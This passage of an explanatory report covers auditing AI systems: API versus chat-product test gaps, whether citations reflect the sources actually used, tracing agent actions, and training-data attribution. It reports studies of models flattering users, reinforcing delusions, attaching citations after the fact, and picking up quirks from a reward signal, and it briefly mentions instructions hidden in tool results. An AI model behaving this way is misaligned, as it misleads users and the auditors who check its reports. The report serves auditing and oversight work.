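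Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The API versions were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat products.

Individual results varied far more than these averages. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. The test uses pairs of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The writer did nothing wrong in one post, and the other reverses the story so that the writer is at fault. A model fails if it clears both writers. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of pairs through the API and on 44.2% in the chat product. The chat product did not always score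 lower. On the social-bias questions, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% in the chat product and 91.5% through the API.

Someone choosing between products may care more about their order than their scores. Wang and colleagues compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Its average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. WinoGrande, a test of choosing the right word to fill a gap in a sentence, is close to that average:

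| System | API score | API rank | Chat score | Chat rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 97.3% | 1 | 94.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 97.0% | 2 | 92.0% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 94.4% | 3 | 87.1% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.4% | 4 | 93.3% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 5 | 75.0% | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 6 | 88.3% | 5 | 1 |
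| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 7 | 89.0% | 4 | 9 |

(The third and fourth API scores are equal after rounding, and the published correlation implies this order.) The squared differences add up to 28, and for n systems

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API and loses to it narrowly in the chat product.

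Correlations are low partly because scores are close together. On a test of academic subjects where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On a factual-knowledge test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. An API ranking therefore seems a fair guide to large differences between products but a poor one to the small differences that separate the leaders. People still notice small differences when a company releases a new version. Through the API, the fast "Instant" forms of GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. The API and chat versions of GPT 5.4 Thinking differed by 5.0.

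### Looking for the layer responsible

The system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the difference in consistency between the API versions and the chat products. For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues found public copies of the prompt and added them to the API requests. This lowered agreement between API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%.

Adding the prompts did not make their accuracy match. The mean absolute gap, which keeps opposite differences from canceling out, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The individual results in the paper's appendix give lower averages, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

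Adding the prompts changed the API scores on individual tests, but large movements towards the chat scores and away from them nearly cancelled out in the average. On WinoGrande, the prompt cut the gap between Gemini 3 Flash Fast's API and chat scores from 5.0 points to 0.2. On the sycophancy test, it lowered the same model's API score from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the chat product's 66.8%. On a test of choosing the sensible end to a story, it lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the chat product scored 91.3%. This last result suggests that the circulated text was incomplete or out of date, or that something else in the product offsets its effect.

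Changing the randomness of the API model's word choice made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight trials. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made a significant difference in one of eight.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the chat product ran the same version of each model, because companies don't generally disclose which version produced a given chat answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from different models, in which case the second premise is false and the third may still be true. Hidden routing could have the same effect. The researchers compared accounts and found no significant differences, but that comparison would not detect routing that treats all accounts alike. Earlier turns may also have affected the answers. The main text describes a new chat for every question, whereas an appendix describes 200 bias questions accumulating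 in one session. When the researchers reran those questions in separate chats for two systems, the scores hardly changed. The study is good evidence that the API and the chat product give different results, but it doesn't show which layer is responsible.

Neumann and Singh predicted this kind of difficulty in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025). They argue that most audits test either the bare model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers" between them. Researchers who study those layers usually test one at a time, but the layers affect one another, so separate tests can miss their combined effects. The experiment with circulated prompts has this weakness because it added only one layer.

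Their criticism applies better to tests of the model than to tests of the finished product. A product test includes the middle layers, so its results reflect their combined effect. It can't show how much each layer contributes, but that matters much less to someone deciding whether to use the product than to whoever has to repair it.

### Long conversations

Benchmark questions are short and have known answers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the two routes in conversations with a user who was sliding into conspiracy theories or delusions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. The researchers ran 14 opening messages through GPT-4o and GPT-5, each by API and in ChatGPT, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the ChatGPT messages across by hand. Two of them graded every reply for negative behaviours, such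 as reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as suggesting outside help. Each instance counted from 1 to 3 according to its strength, and the figures below are average totals per reply:

| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

Testing through the API made GPT-4o look worse than it did in ChatGPT and GPT-5 look better. The result for GPT-4o is much firmer. For GPT-5, the difference in negative behaviour is smaller than the standard error of either figure, and the difference in positive behaviour is larger but still uncertain, with 14 conversations in each group. The errors compound when someone compares the models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, negative behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 in the API and 3.3 in ChatGPT, so an API test alone would have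 roughly doubled the apparent improvement.

The gap also depended on the length of the conversation, which a test of single replies would not have shown. In the early turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and heightened emotion more through the API, but by about the fifteenth turn the two routes had converged.

Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from early October 2025 with those that SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted, had published in mid-August for the same 14 openings. GPT-4o had hardly changed, but GPT-5 had gone from showing about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive to roughly the reverse. Both GPT-5 tests used the same endpoint, the named address to which a program sends its requests. OpenAI's documentation describes this endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest", as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the version could change while the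 name stayed the same. Two teams testing what they both called the same model two months apart could therefore have reported opposite findings and both been right.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers accessed OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. An intermediary may therefore cause some of the apparent difference between API and product.

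### Gaps in both directions

Several smaller comparisons suggest that chat products do not differ from the API in a consistent way. An auditor could correct for a consistent difference, such as chat products always being more cautious.

Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim based on misused evolutionary biology. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast rated it about 75 out of 100 through the API and 72 on the web. In February 2026, the API rating was still 75, but 13 of 15 web runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. Gemini 3 Pro instead gave a higher rating on the web, averaging 36, than through the API, where it gave 15. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 every time through the API. The web product can also change while the API ratings stay the same. Grok 4's web ratings ranged from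 10 to 92 in late October 2025 and from 70 to 75 in early November, while its API average remained 24.8. xAI did not announce a change.

In the largest of these studies, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 prompts to five models, 100 times each through the API and 100 times each through the consumer products, for 30,000 responses in all. The models answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% in the consumer products. For the prompts that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%. Only Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its consumer product. On single prompts, the difference could also run in either direction. On one very-high-risk question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly in all 100 API runs and in none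 in its chat product, whereas GPT-5.3 did so once through the API and 25 times in ChatGPT.

When a prompt mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok always answered directly through the API and never did in its chat product. This does not necessarily make the chat product safer. Cantor and colleagues counted a referral to a crisis line as a direct answer if it responded to the request, so some of the caution they measured may have been unhelpful.

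The evidence on content moderation is weaker. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared web and API answers to 100 sensitive statements. GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated Gemini's web answer more restricted in 18 cases and its API answer more restricted in 9. For ChatGPT, the counts were 18 and 13. Human annotators found much smaller differences, with counts of 6 and 4 for Gemini and 3 and 1 for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku, another judge, gave counts of 78 and 5 for ChatGPT. The judges differ too much to establish the size of the gap. The researchers also put their own instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message on the web, and placement alone can change an answer.

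On health questions, answers from ChatGPT and the API differed mostly in manner. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges of Auditing* that GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of ChatGPT answers and 54% of API answers. GPT-5.4 did so in 52% of ChatGPT answers and 77% of API answers. The diagnoses, tests and treatments mentioned differed little between ChatGPT and the API.

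The sources differed more. Two answers to the same question by the same route shared only about 17% of the webpages they cited, and answers by different routes shared 11%, so the route doesn't explain the whole mismatch. Pu and colleagues also cite a study of news recommendations by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025), which found that ChatGPT and the API differed in which sources they chose and how varied those sources were.

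### The case for the API

API testing is still reasonable, because chat products are hard to test at scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours, and they warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use. Lipphardt and colleagues could not get their automation to work, so they typed in every statement by hand. An API handles thousands of requests cheaply, and another team can repeat them.

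The API also lets a researcher change one thing and keep the rest constant, which is more important for explaining behaviour. A researcher can write the system prompt, remove a sentence and measure the effect, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT's own system prompt. However, OpenAI still runs the servers and may change which model an endpoint's name refers to. Requesting a dated version, where OpenAI offers one, reduces that risk.

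Other companies also use these models through the API. Cantor and colleagues point out that a children's game or counselling app built on an API lacks the protections of the developer's own chat product unless its builder adds some. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT and declared the model safe for such an app would be making the same mistake in reverse. For these products, the API results are the more relevant warning.

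### Matching the test to the claim

An API test supports claims about a particular model version under the settings the tester chose. It is better for finding out what a model tends to do by itself, or whether a given instruction changes its behaviour. A test in the chat product supports claims about what users with similar accounts and settings received at the time. It can show that the product gives dangerous advice, but usually not why. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and search, which made their comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use. Their 3.4-point result therefore shouldn't be read as the error in applying an API score to a typical customer.

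Running a sample of the same questions through both routes tests the third premise directly. If the answers agree on the behaviour being tested, a larger API test becomes reasonable evidence about that behaviour in the product, at least until either route changes. Agreement on some other behaviour is not enough. For example, the health answers named similar treatments by both routes, but this does not show that they were equally easy to read.

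Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer a stable endpoint for evaluating their chat products, and Pu and colleagues want regulators to require something similar for consumer health AI. OpenAI's "chat-latest" endpoints already supplied the model that ChatGPT uses, but the results for GPT-4o show that this is not enough without ChatGPT's routing, instructions and filters.

The brokerage is better placed than most outside auditors because its assistant reaches the model through an API, so it can replay a customer's request exactly as the assistant sent it. The customer's message alone rarely produces Fund A, so an outsider who sent the rented model only that message would wrongly clear the app.

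## Sources cited and sources used: passages, tool results and earlier turns

When an auditor replays a request exactly as the brokerage's assistant sent it, the request includes the fund fact sheets that the assistant's software retrieved. The auditor can open the sheet that the answer cites and confirm that it supports the sentence about quarterly payments. This doesn't show that the sheet changed the answer, because the model may have learned about the payments in training and would then have written the same sentence without the sheet.

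Support, citation and influence can come apart in several ways:

| What happened | Sheet supports the sentence | Model cites the sheet | Sheet changed the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the payment dates from the sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model knew the dates from training and added the link | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model took the dates from the sheet but linked to another page | Yes | No | Yes |
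| The model misread a quarterly fee as a quarterly payment | No | Yes | Yes |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. It uses the term "post-rationalisation" for adding a source to an answer the model already had.

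An uncited passage can also affect the output. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the articles that the dataset lists as evidence. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. One cited document had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. By this measure, a document counts as influential even if removing it changes only the citations. Even so, the model's perfect citation score was little help in identifying which documents affected the output.

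### How ContextCite measures influence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed a way to measure influence without relying on the model's own citations. It starts from an answer the model has already written:

1. Split the supplied material, such as retrieved articles, into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of the sources.
3. Calculate how probable the original answer is, given what remains. The model doesn't write a new answer.
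4. Repeat this with other random subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sources were present.

If p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 when source i is present and 0 when it is not, the linear model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weights w are the attribution scores. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which suits a linear formula better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This reduces the computation needed, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

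ContextCite assigns scores only to the sources. It holds the user's question fixed, and when it attributes one sentence of a longer answer, it also holds fixed the text generated before that sentence. It treats a system prompt the same way unless the analyst counts it as a source, and it never scores the training data.

In the brokerage example, most of the fixed system prompt's effect goes into b, and the rest goes into the fact sheet's score. This calculation treats the sheet as the only source and "Fund A" as the answer, and it ignores the LASSO penalty. With the system prompt, adding the sheet raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and its log-odds from 0 to 2.20, so b is 0 and the sheet scores 2.20. Without the system prompt, adding the sheet raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and the log-odds from −2.20 to −0.85, so b is −2.20 and the sheet scores 1.35. The published algorithm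 calculates b but returns only the weights.

Other methods define sources differently. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) allows a source to be any stretch of the input, which could include the system prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lets the analyst exclude template text and the user's question. Its method can also work from the wording of the answers alone, by measuring how similar each new answer is to the original, so it suits an auditor who can change the input but cannot see the model's probabilities.

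### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model had answered a question and cited its sources, they copied a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

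These rates have no control, so they don't establish how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one set of 69 cases, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited the passage in all 69 cases without the planted words and somewhere in its new answer in 58 cases with them, so the 58 citations are not evidence of post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues meant to count only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have the same problem.

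Khan and Bhuyan's main measure avoids this problem by planting words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the words restores the original input, and the model had already answered that input without citing the passage for the claim. The planted words led the model to cite the passage for the claim in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 2.9% on one based on web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the model, the planted words and the way of counting all differed.

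In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

So a few matching words can change which passage the model cites. But the experiment doesn't establish where the answer came from, because it could have come from the article on Ledger both times. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage now contained the words.

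They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers. None was detectably more faithful in its citations, and one was 3 points worse on the web dataset. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. A large improvement would have been surprising, because the training never rewarded the agents for citing the passage they had used.

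### Passages against stored knowledge

Changing a fact in the passages shows more directly where an answer came from. The brokerage's auditor could change "quarterly" to "monthly" throughout the fact sheet and ask again. If the assistant now writes "monthly", it is relying on the sheet, but if it still writes "quarterly", it is relying on what it learned in training.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with numbers, mostly dates, in answers to 800 questions per model. They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither value.

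| Model | Claims that kept the original value | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited a passage about as often when they ignored it as when they followed it. The rate tended to rise with size among the Qwen models. But the largest has only 14 billion parameters and all six models are from 2024, so the table is weak evidence about the much larger models in current assistants.

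The rates also depend on how far the new date was from the true one. In the main experiment, the gap was 18 to 40 years. The 14B model's rate fell to 8.5% when the gap was only 2 to 5 years and rose to 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years. A model may have used the true date in the original passage and then rejected an absurd one in the edited passage, which this test would count as an answer from memory. The 14B model evidently detected many of the edits, since in about a quarter of its cases it gave the passage's value, added another value as the correct one and disputed the source.

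In the first version of the experiment, the researchers changed the dates in the text of the passages but overlooked the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" therefore still gave the true year, and the researchers counted the model's answer as coming from memory when it may have come from the heading. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did not detect the answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured such checkers by AUROC, the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers attribute this to the models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That may be right for ordinary citations, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited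 passages no longer contained the original value. The cited passage therefore contradicted the claim, and a good checker should have flagged it. Real passages normally agree with the model's memory, so even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

ContextCite did no better, with an AUROC of 0.51 on the 7B model, probably because removing a passage changes little if the model can produce the answer without it.

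In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents. They mixed passages from those documents with passages the models had not seen in fine-tuning, and applied four attribution methods. Three of the methods, including ContextCite, tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the model had seen in fine-tuning, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

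Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because in their view a passage that supports the answer should get the same score whether or not the model already knew its content. But ContextCite is designed to measure the effect of removing a passage, so a low score is correct when removal has little effect. That score misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the passage was irrelevant. The labels used by Trinh and colleagues also record where the model could have found the information, not where it did, so a method could measure influence well and still fail their test.

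Deleting every passage and asking again doesn't isolate memory either, because what a model recalls without passages is a poor guide to what it recalls with them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier research on six models that could answer questions from memory. In over 60% of cases, they stopped doing so when any text preceded the question, even an irrelevant passage on medieval poetry. Abbas and colleagues also found that the 7B model could give the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet followed the edited passages in 191 of them.

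A passage's apparent authority can also affect whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a claim's content constant and varied the authority attributed to it, which shifted the model between relying on context and relying on memory. They reproduced 30% to 68% of that shift by swapping certain internal values, located separately for each task, between matched high-authority and low-authority prompts. When they used a location learned on a different task, the swap closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned on the same task. A detector built on such signals may therefore need rebuilding for each kind of question.

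Two other studies also examine a model's internal states. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier can tell from these states whether the model is drawing on context or memory, even when the two agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports that its method finds average differences between documents from the training data and other documents, but cannot certify the source of any single answer. An auditor investigating one customer's complaint needs to know the source of a single answer, and few outside auditors have access to a model's internal states.

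### Actions that began many steps earlier

An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) can act on information from much earlier in the task, because each tool result stays in its input until the software removes it.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has moved house and asks a shop's assistant to update an address. The customer prefers not to type the new address and suggests looking in past orders. At step 12, a tool returns an order with the ZIP code 77242. The agent then looks into the customer's separate request for a cheaper tablet, before using the address to update a pending order at step 17 and the account at step 18. The ZIP code is not in the customer's messages, and step 17 contains only a copy, so someone who checked only one of these would miss its source, the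 old order. If the code turned out to be wrong, it would need to be corrected there.

A tool result can also contain instructions hidden in a web page or document. An audit that varied only the user's messages would leave those instructions in place in every run and might blame the user for what the agent did.

When several agents work together, errors can pass from one to another with their citations attached. In a case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent recorded pension fund figures and cited a report that did not support them. A second agent copied the figures and the citation into the final report. This matched the research agent's note, so a check of that step alone would have found nothing wrong. Finding the error required comparing the note with the cited report.

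To test how well software can trace an agent's actions to their sources, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about the actions of two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, in simulated tasks. Each question covers one aspect of an action, such as which policy the model followed or where a value came from, because one action can have several sources. For example, an airline's AI agent may cancel a booking because of a refund policy and the customer's confirmation, but take the booking number from the customer's first message. In a typical case for GPT-4.1, about 23 steps came before the action, and the source was five steps back.

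GPT-5.6 proposed the reference answers and people checked them. At least one of two reviewers questioned the source in 17.6% of cases, always because another source was also plausible. The reviewers then agreed on one source for each of these cases.

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that works without access to the agent's own model, since companies often offer that model only through an API. *AttriBoT* (2024) had already used small models to approximate what deletion tests on a larger one would show. Liu and colleagues instead give the transcript to a small open model, which serves as a stand-in, and present it with a choice between the action the agent took and an alternative without the detail in question. For the ZIP code, the alternative is to act without committing to that code. They then calculate how sensitive the stand-in's preference is to each token in the transcript, and give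 more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question:

weight of token i = sensitivityᵢ × exp(relevanceᵢ / τ)

Here τ sets how much relevance counts. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't score higher just because they are long. The full system uses three stand-in models with two to three billion parameters each. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. If not, a slightly larger model chooses among their top candidates.

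On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, this system identified the right source 64.5% of the time. The best of the commercial models that Liu and colleagues asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the average conceals large differences:

| What the question asks about | Stand-in system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy an action followed | 85.9% | 54.3% |
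| How an earlier failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The stand-ins are poorly suited to tracing a value. In 73% of their errors on such questions, they chose a later step that repeated the value, such as step 17 in the ZIP code example. They are much better than Sonnet at finding the relevant policy, where Sonnet tended to choose a general statement of what the agent could do.

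This method can credit any step in the transcript, including the system prompt, so it covers more kinds of input than ContextCite normally does. But it uses a stand-in model instead of running the model that acted, and the two were trained differently. Suppose an airline's agent had been fine-tuned to cancel bookings at the slightest request. A stand-in would still credit the refund policy and the customer's confirmation, because those are the best reasons in the transcript. It also couldn't credit a hidden system message or private reasoning that the transcript leaves out.

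High scores on the benchmark wouldn't remove this doubt, because the reference answers come from reading transcripts, not from changing them and rerunning the agent. They record which step best explains an action to someone reading the transcript. One of Liu and colleagues' results fits this interpretation. On the smaller set of actions by Qwen3.5-9B, some stand-ins found the reference source more often than Qwen3.5-9B did as its own stand-in, although they were worse at predicting its actions. Liu and colleagues present the method as tracing the visible history of an action, not its causes inside the model. An auditor could use it to shortlist steps and then, where the agent's model is available, change those steps and rerun the agent.

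### Earlier turns and stored memory

Earlier turns influence an answer in the same way as old tool results, but how much depends on what they contain. They hardly affected the answers when Wang and colleagues reran short, unrelated bias questions. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations about delusions, however, the gap between GPT-4o's API and chat versions closed as the conversations went on.

A direct test for the brokerage would be to ask about the $8,000 in a new chat, at the end of a long conversation about retirement income, and in an account whose stored memory contains "cautious, saving for a house". Each version needs many runs, close together in time. If the long conversation changes the recommendation, the auditor can remove its turns one at a time to find out which ones matter, and then in groups, in case the customer mentioned a preference twice.

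The auditor should test stored memory separately, by editing or deleting the note where the software keeps it, because typing the same information into the chat may have a different effect, as it did with the political labels that Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues tried. Even then, the note may not be the original source. "Cautious" could be the customer's own word or a conclusion the model drew in an earlier session, and the current transcript wouldn't show which.

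### When an excerpt reverses the conclusion

Auditors often work from excerpts, because complaints tend to include only the part of a conversation that seemed wrong. Another of Liu and colleagues' transcripts, again from a shop's assistant, shows how risky this is. The shop's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The steps just before the update were:

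| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agent asks for the new address and promises to confirm it |
| 10 | The customer gives an address in New York |
| 11 | The agent repeats the address and asks for a yes or no |
| 12 | The customer says yes |
| 13 | The agent updates the account |

The full transcript shows that the agent followed the policy, but an excerpt without steps 11 and 12 would make it look as if the agent had broken the policy by changing the account immediately after receiving an address.

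An excerpt can also hide who asked for an action. In one of the airline transcripts, a customer wants to cancel two bookings. The agent explains that one is a basic economy ticket, which the customer can't cancel for a refund, and offers to cancel only the other. The customer then asks the agent to upgrade the basic ticket to economy and then cancel it. Without that request, the agent seems to change a booking it had just said it couldn't refund, either by mistake or without authorisation. An excerpt that began with the request would make the upgrade look routine, and an auditor checking whether customers were getting round the refund rule would miss the explanation that prompted the request.

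The complete transcript can also mislead an auditor if the software shortened it before passing it to the model. Suppose the software had dropped the confirmation policy before step 11. An auditor reading the full log would attribute the agent's question at step 11 to the policy, although the policy was no longer in the model's input. To avoid this, the brokerage would have to save the exact input for each step, including any summaries, and the auditor would have to run the tests on those inputs.

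## Training data as an influence outside the transcript

Even if the brokerage saved the exact input for every step and let an auditor change any word of it, the auditor could not determine whether the preference for Fund A came from the prompt or from training. Every rerun would use the same weights, so the auditor could not vary the training data.

### Two counterfactuals

Determining whether a behaviour came from the prompt or from training involves two comparisons. The first compares the actual output with what the same model would have written given another prompt. The second compares it with what a model trained without certain data would have written given the same prompt. Testing the effect of the prompt only requires editing text, but testing the effect of training requires a second model, which should differ from the first only in the suspected data. A rival company's model is unsuitable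 because almost everything about its training is different.

In the worked example, the assistant recommended Fund A with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.3 once the auditor removed the system prompt. Suppose the brokerage had also fine-tuned the model on dialogues praising Fund A. The auditor's tests give the top row of this table, and any of the other rows could be true:

| | System prompt present | System prompt removed |
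|---|---|---|
| Model as deployed | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model without the dialogues, if they had no effect | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model without the dialogues, if they caused the preference that remains when the prompt is gone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model without the dialogues, if the prompt works only because of them | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the bottom row is true, the prompt and the dialogues together raise the probability by 0.6, but neither has any effect alone. A Shapley attribution that covered both would assign 0.3 to each, while one that varied only the prompt would assign the full 0.6 to the prompt.

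OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, especially for ChatGPT users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. Anyone comparing prompts would have blamed the personality's system prompt, although the part OpenAI has published asks for playful language and mentions no creatures.

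OpenAI then examined the training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. As the words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

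This is strong circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI does not report the direct comparison of training the same model without the reward. The investigation also relied on reward scores and training samples that outsiders did not have. OpenAI later added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex, its coding tool. An auditor who deleted that line might see the goblins return and learn that the instruction had been suppressing them, but would still not know where they came from.

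### Estimating what training data did

The most direct way to measure the influence of training data is to retrain the model without some of it. Researchers call the change from removing a single example the leave-one-out effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring this effect for every example would take one training run per example, that it varies with the randomness of training, and that it tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. If a thousand web pages give Fund A's payment dates, removing any one of them changes nothing.

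Removing a whole group of training examples is more informative, though the results can be mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mention only one half, if that half was fairly rare. On facts with reasonable support in the data, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts but gained others that the full model had got wrong. With Warsaw removed, for example, the model was less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

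Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. For a training example z and an output q, the score is

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would shift if z counted slightly less in training. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(q) gives the score, which estimates how much worse the model would predict q. A high score means z helped to produce q.

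The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. H is also far too large to invert for a big model, so practical methods simplify it. GradSim leaves it out, and K-FAC approximates it with smaller matrices for each layer.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked these methods on outputs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the relevant feature when it was a certain grammatical pattern, compared with at most 35% when it was a fact. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one half of the fact and 19% named both halves. A sentence that names only half of a fact may still have influenced the answer, so these figures don't prove the scores wrong, but they do show that a high-scoring sentence is often not a source in the ordinary sense.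 The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained each one only once.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

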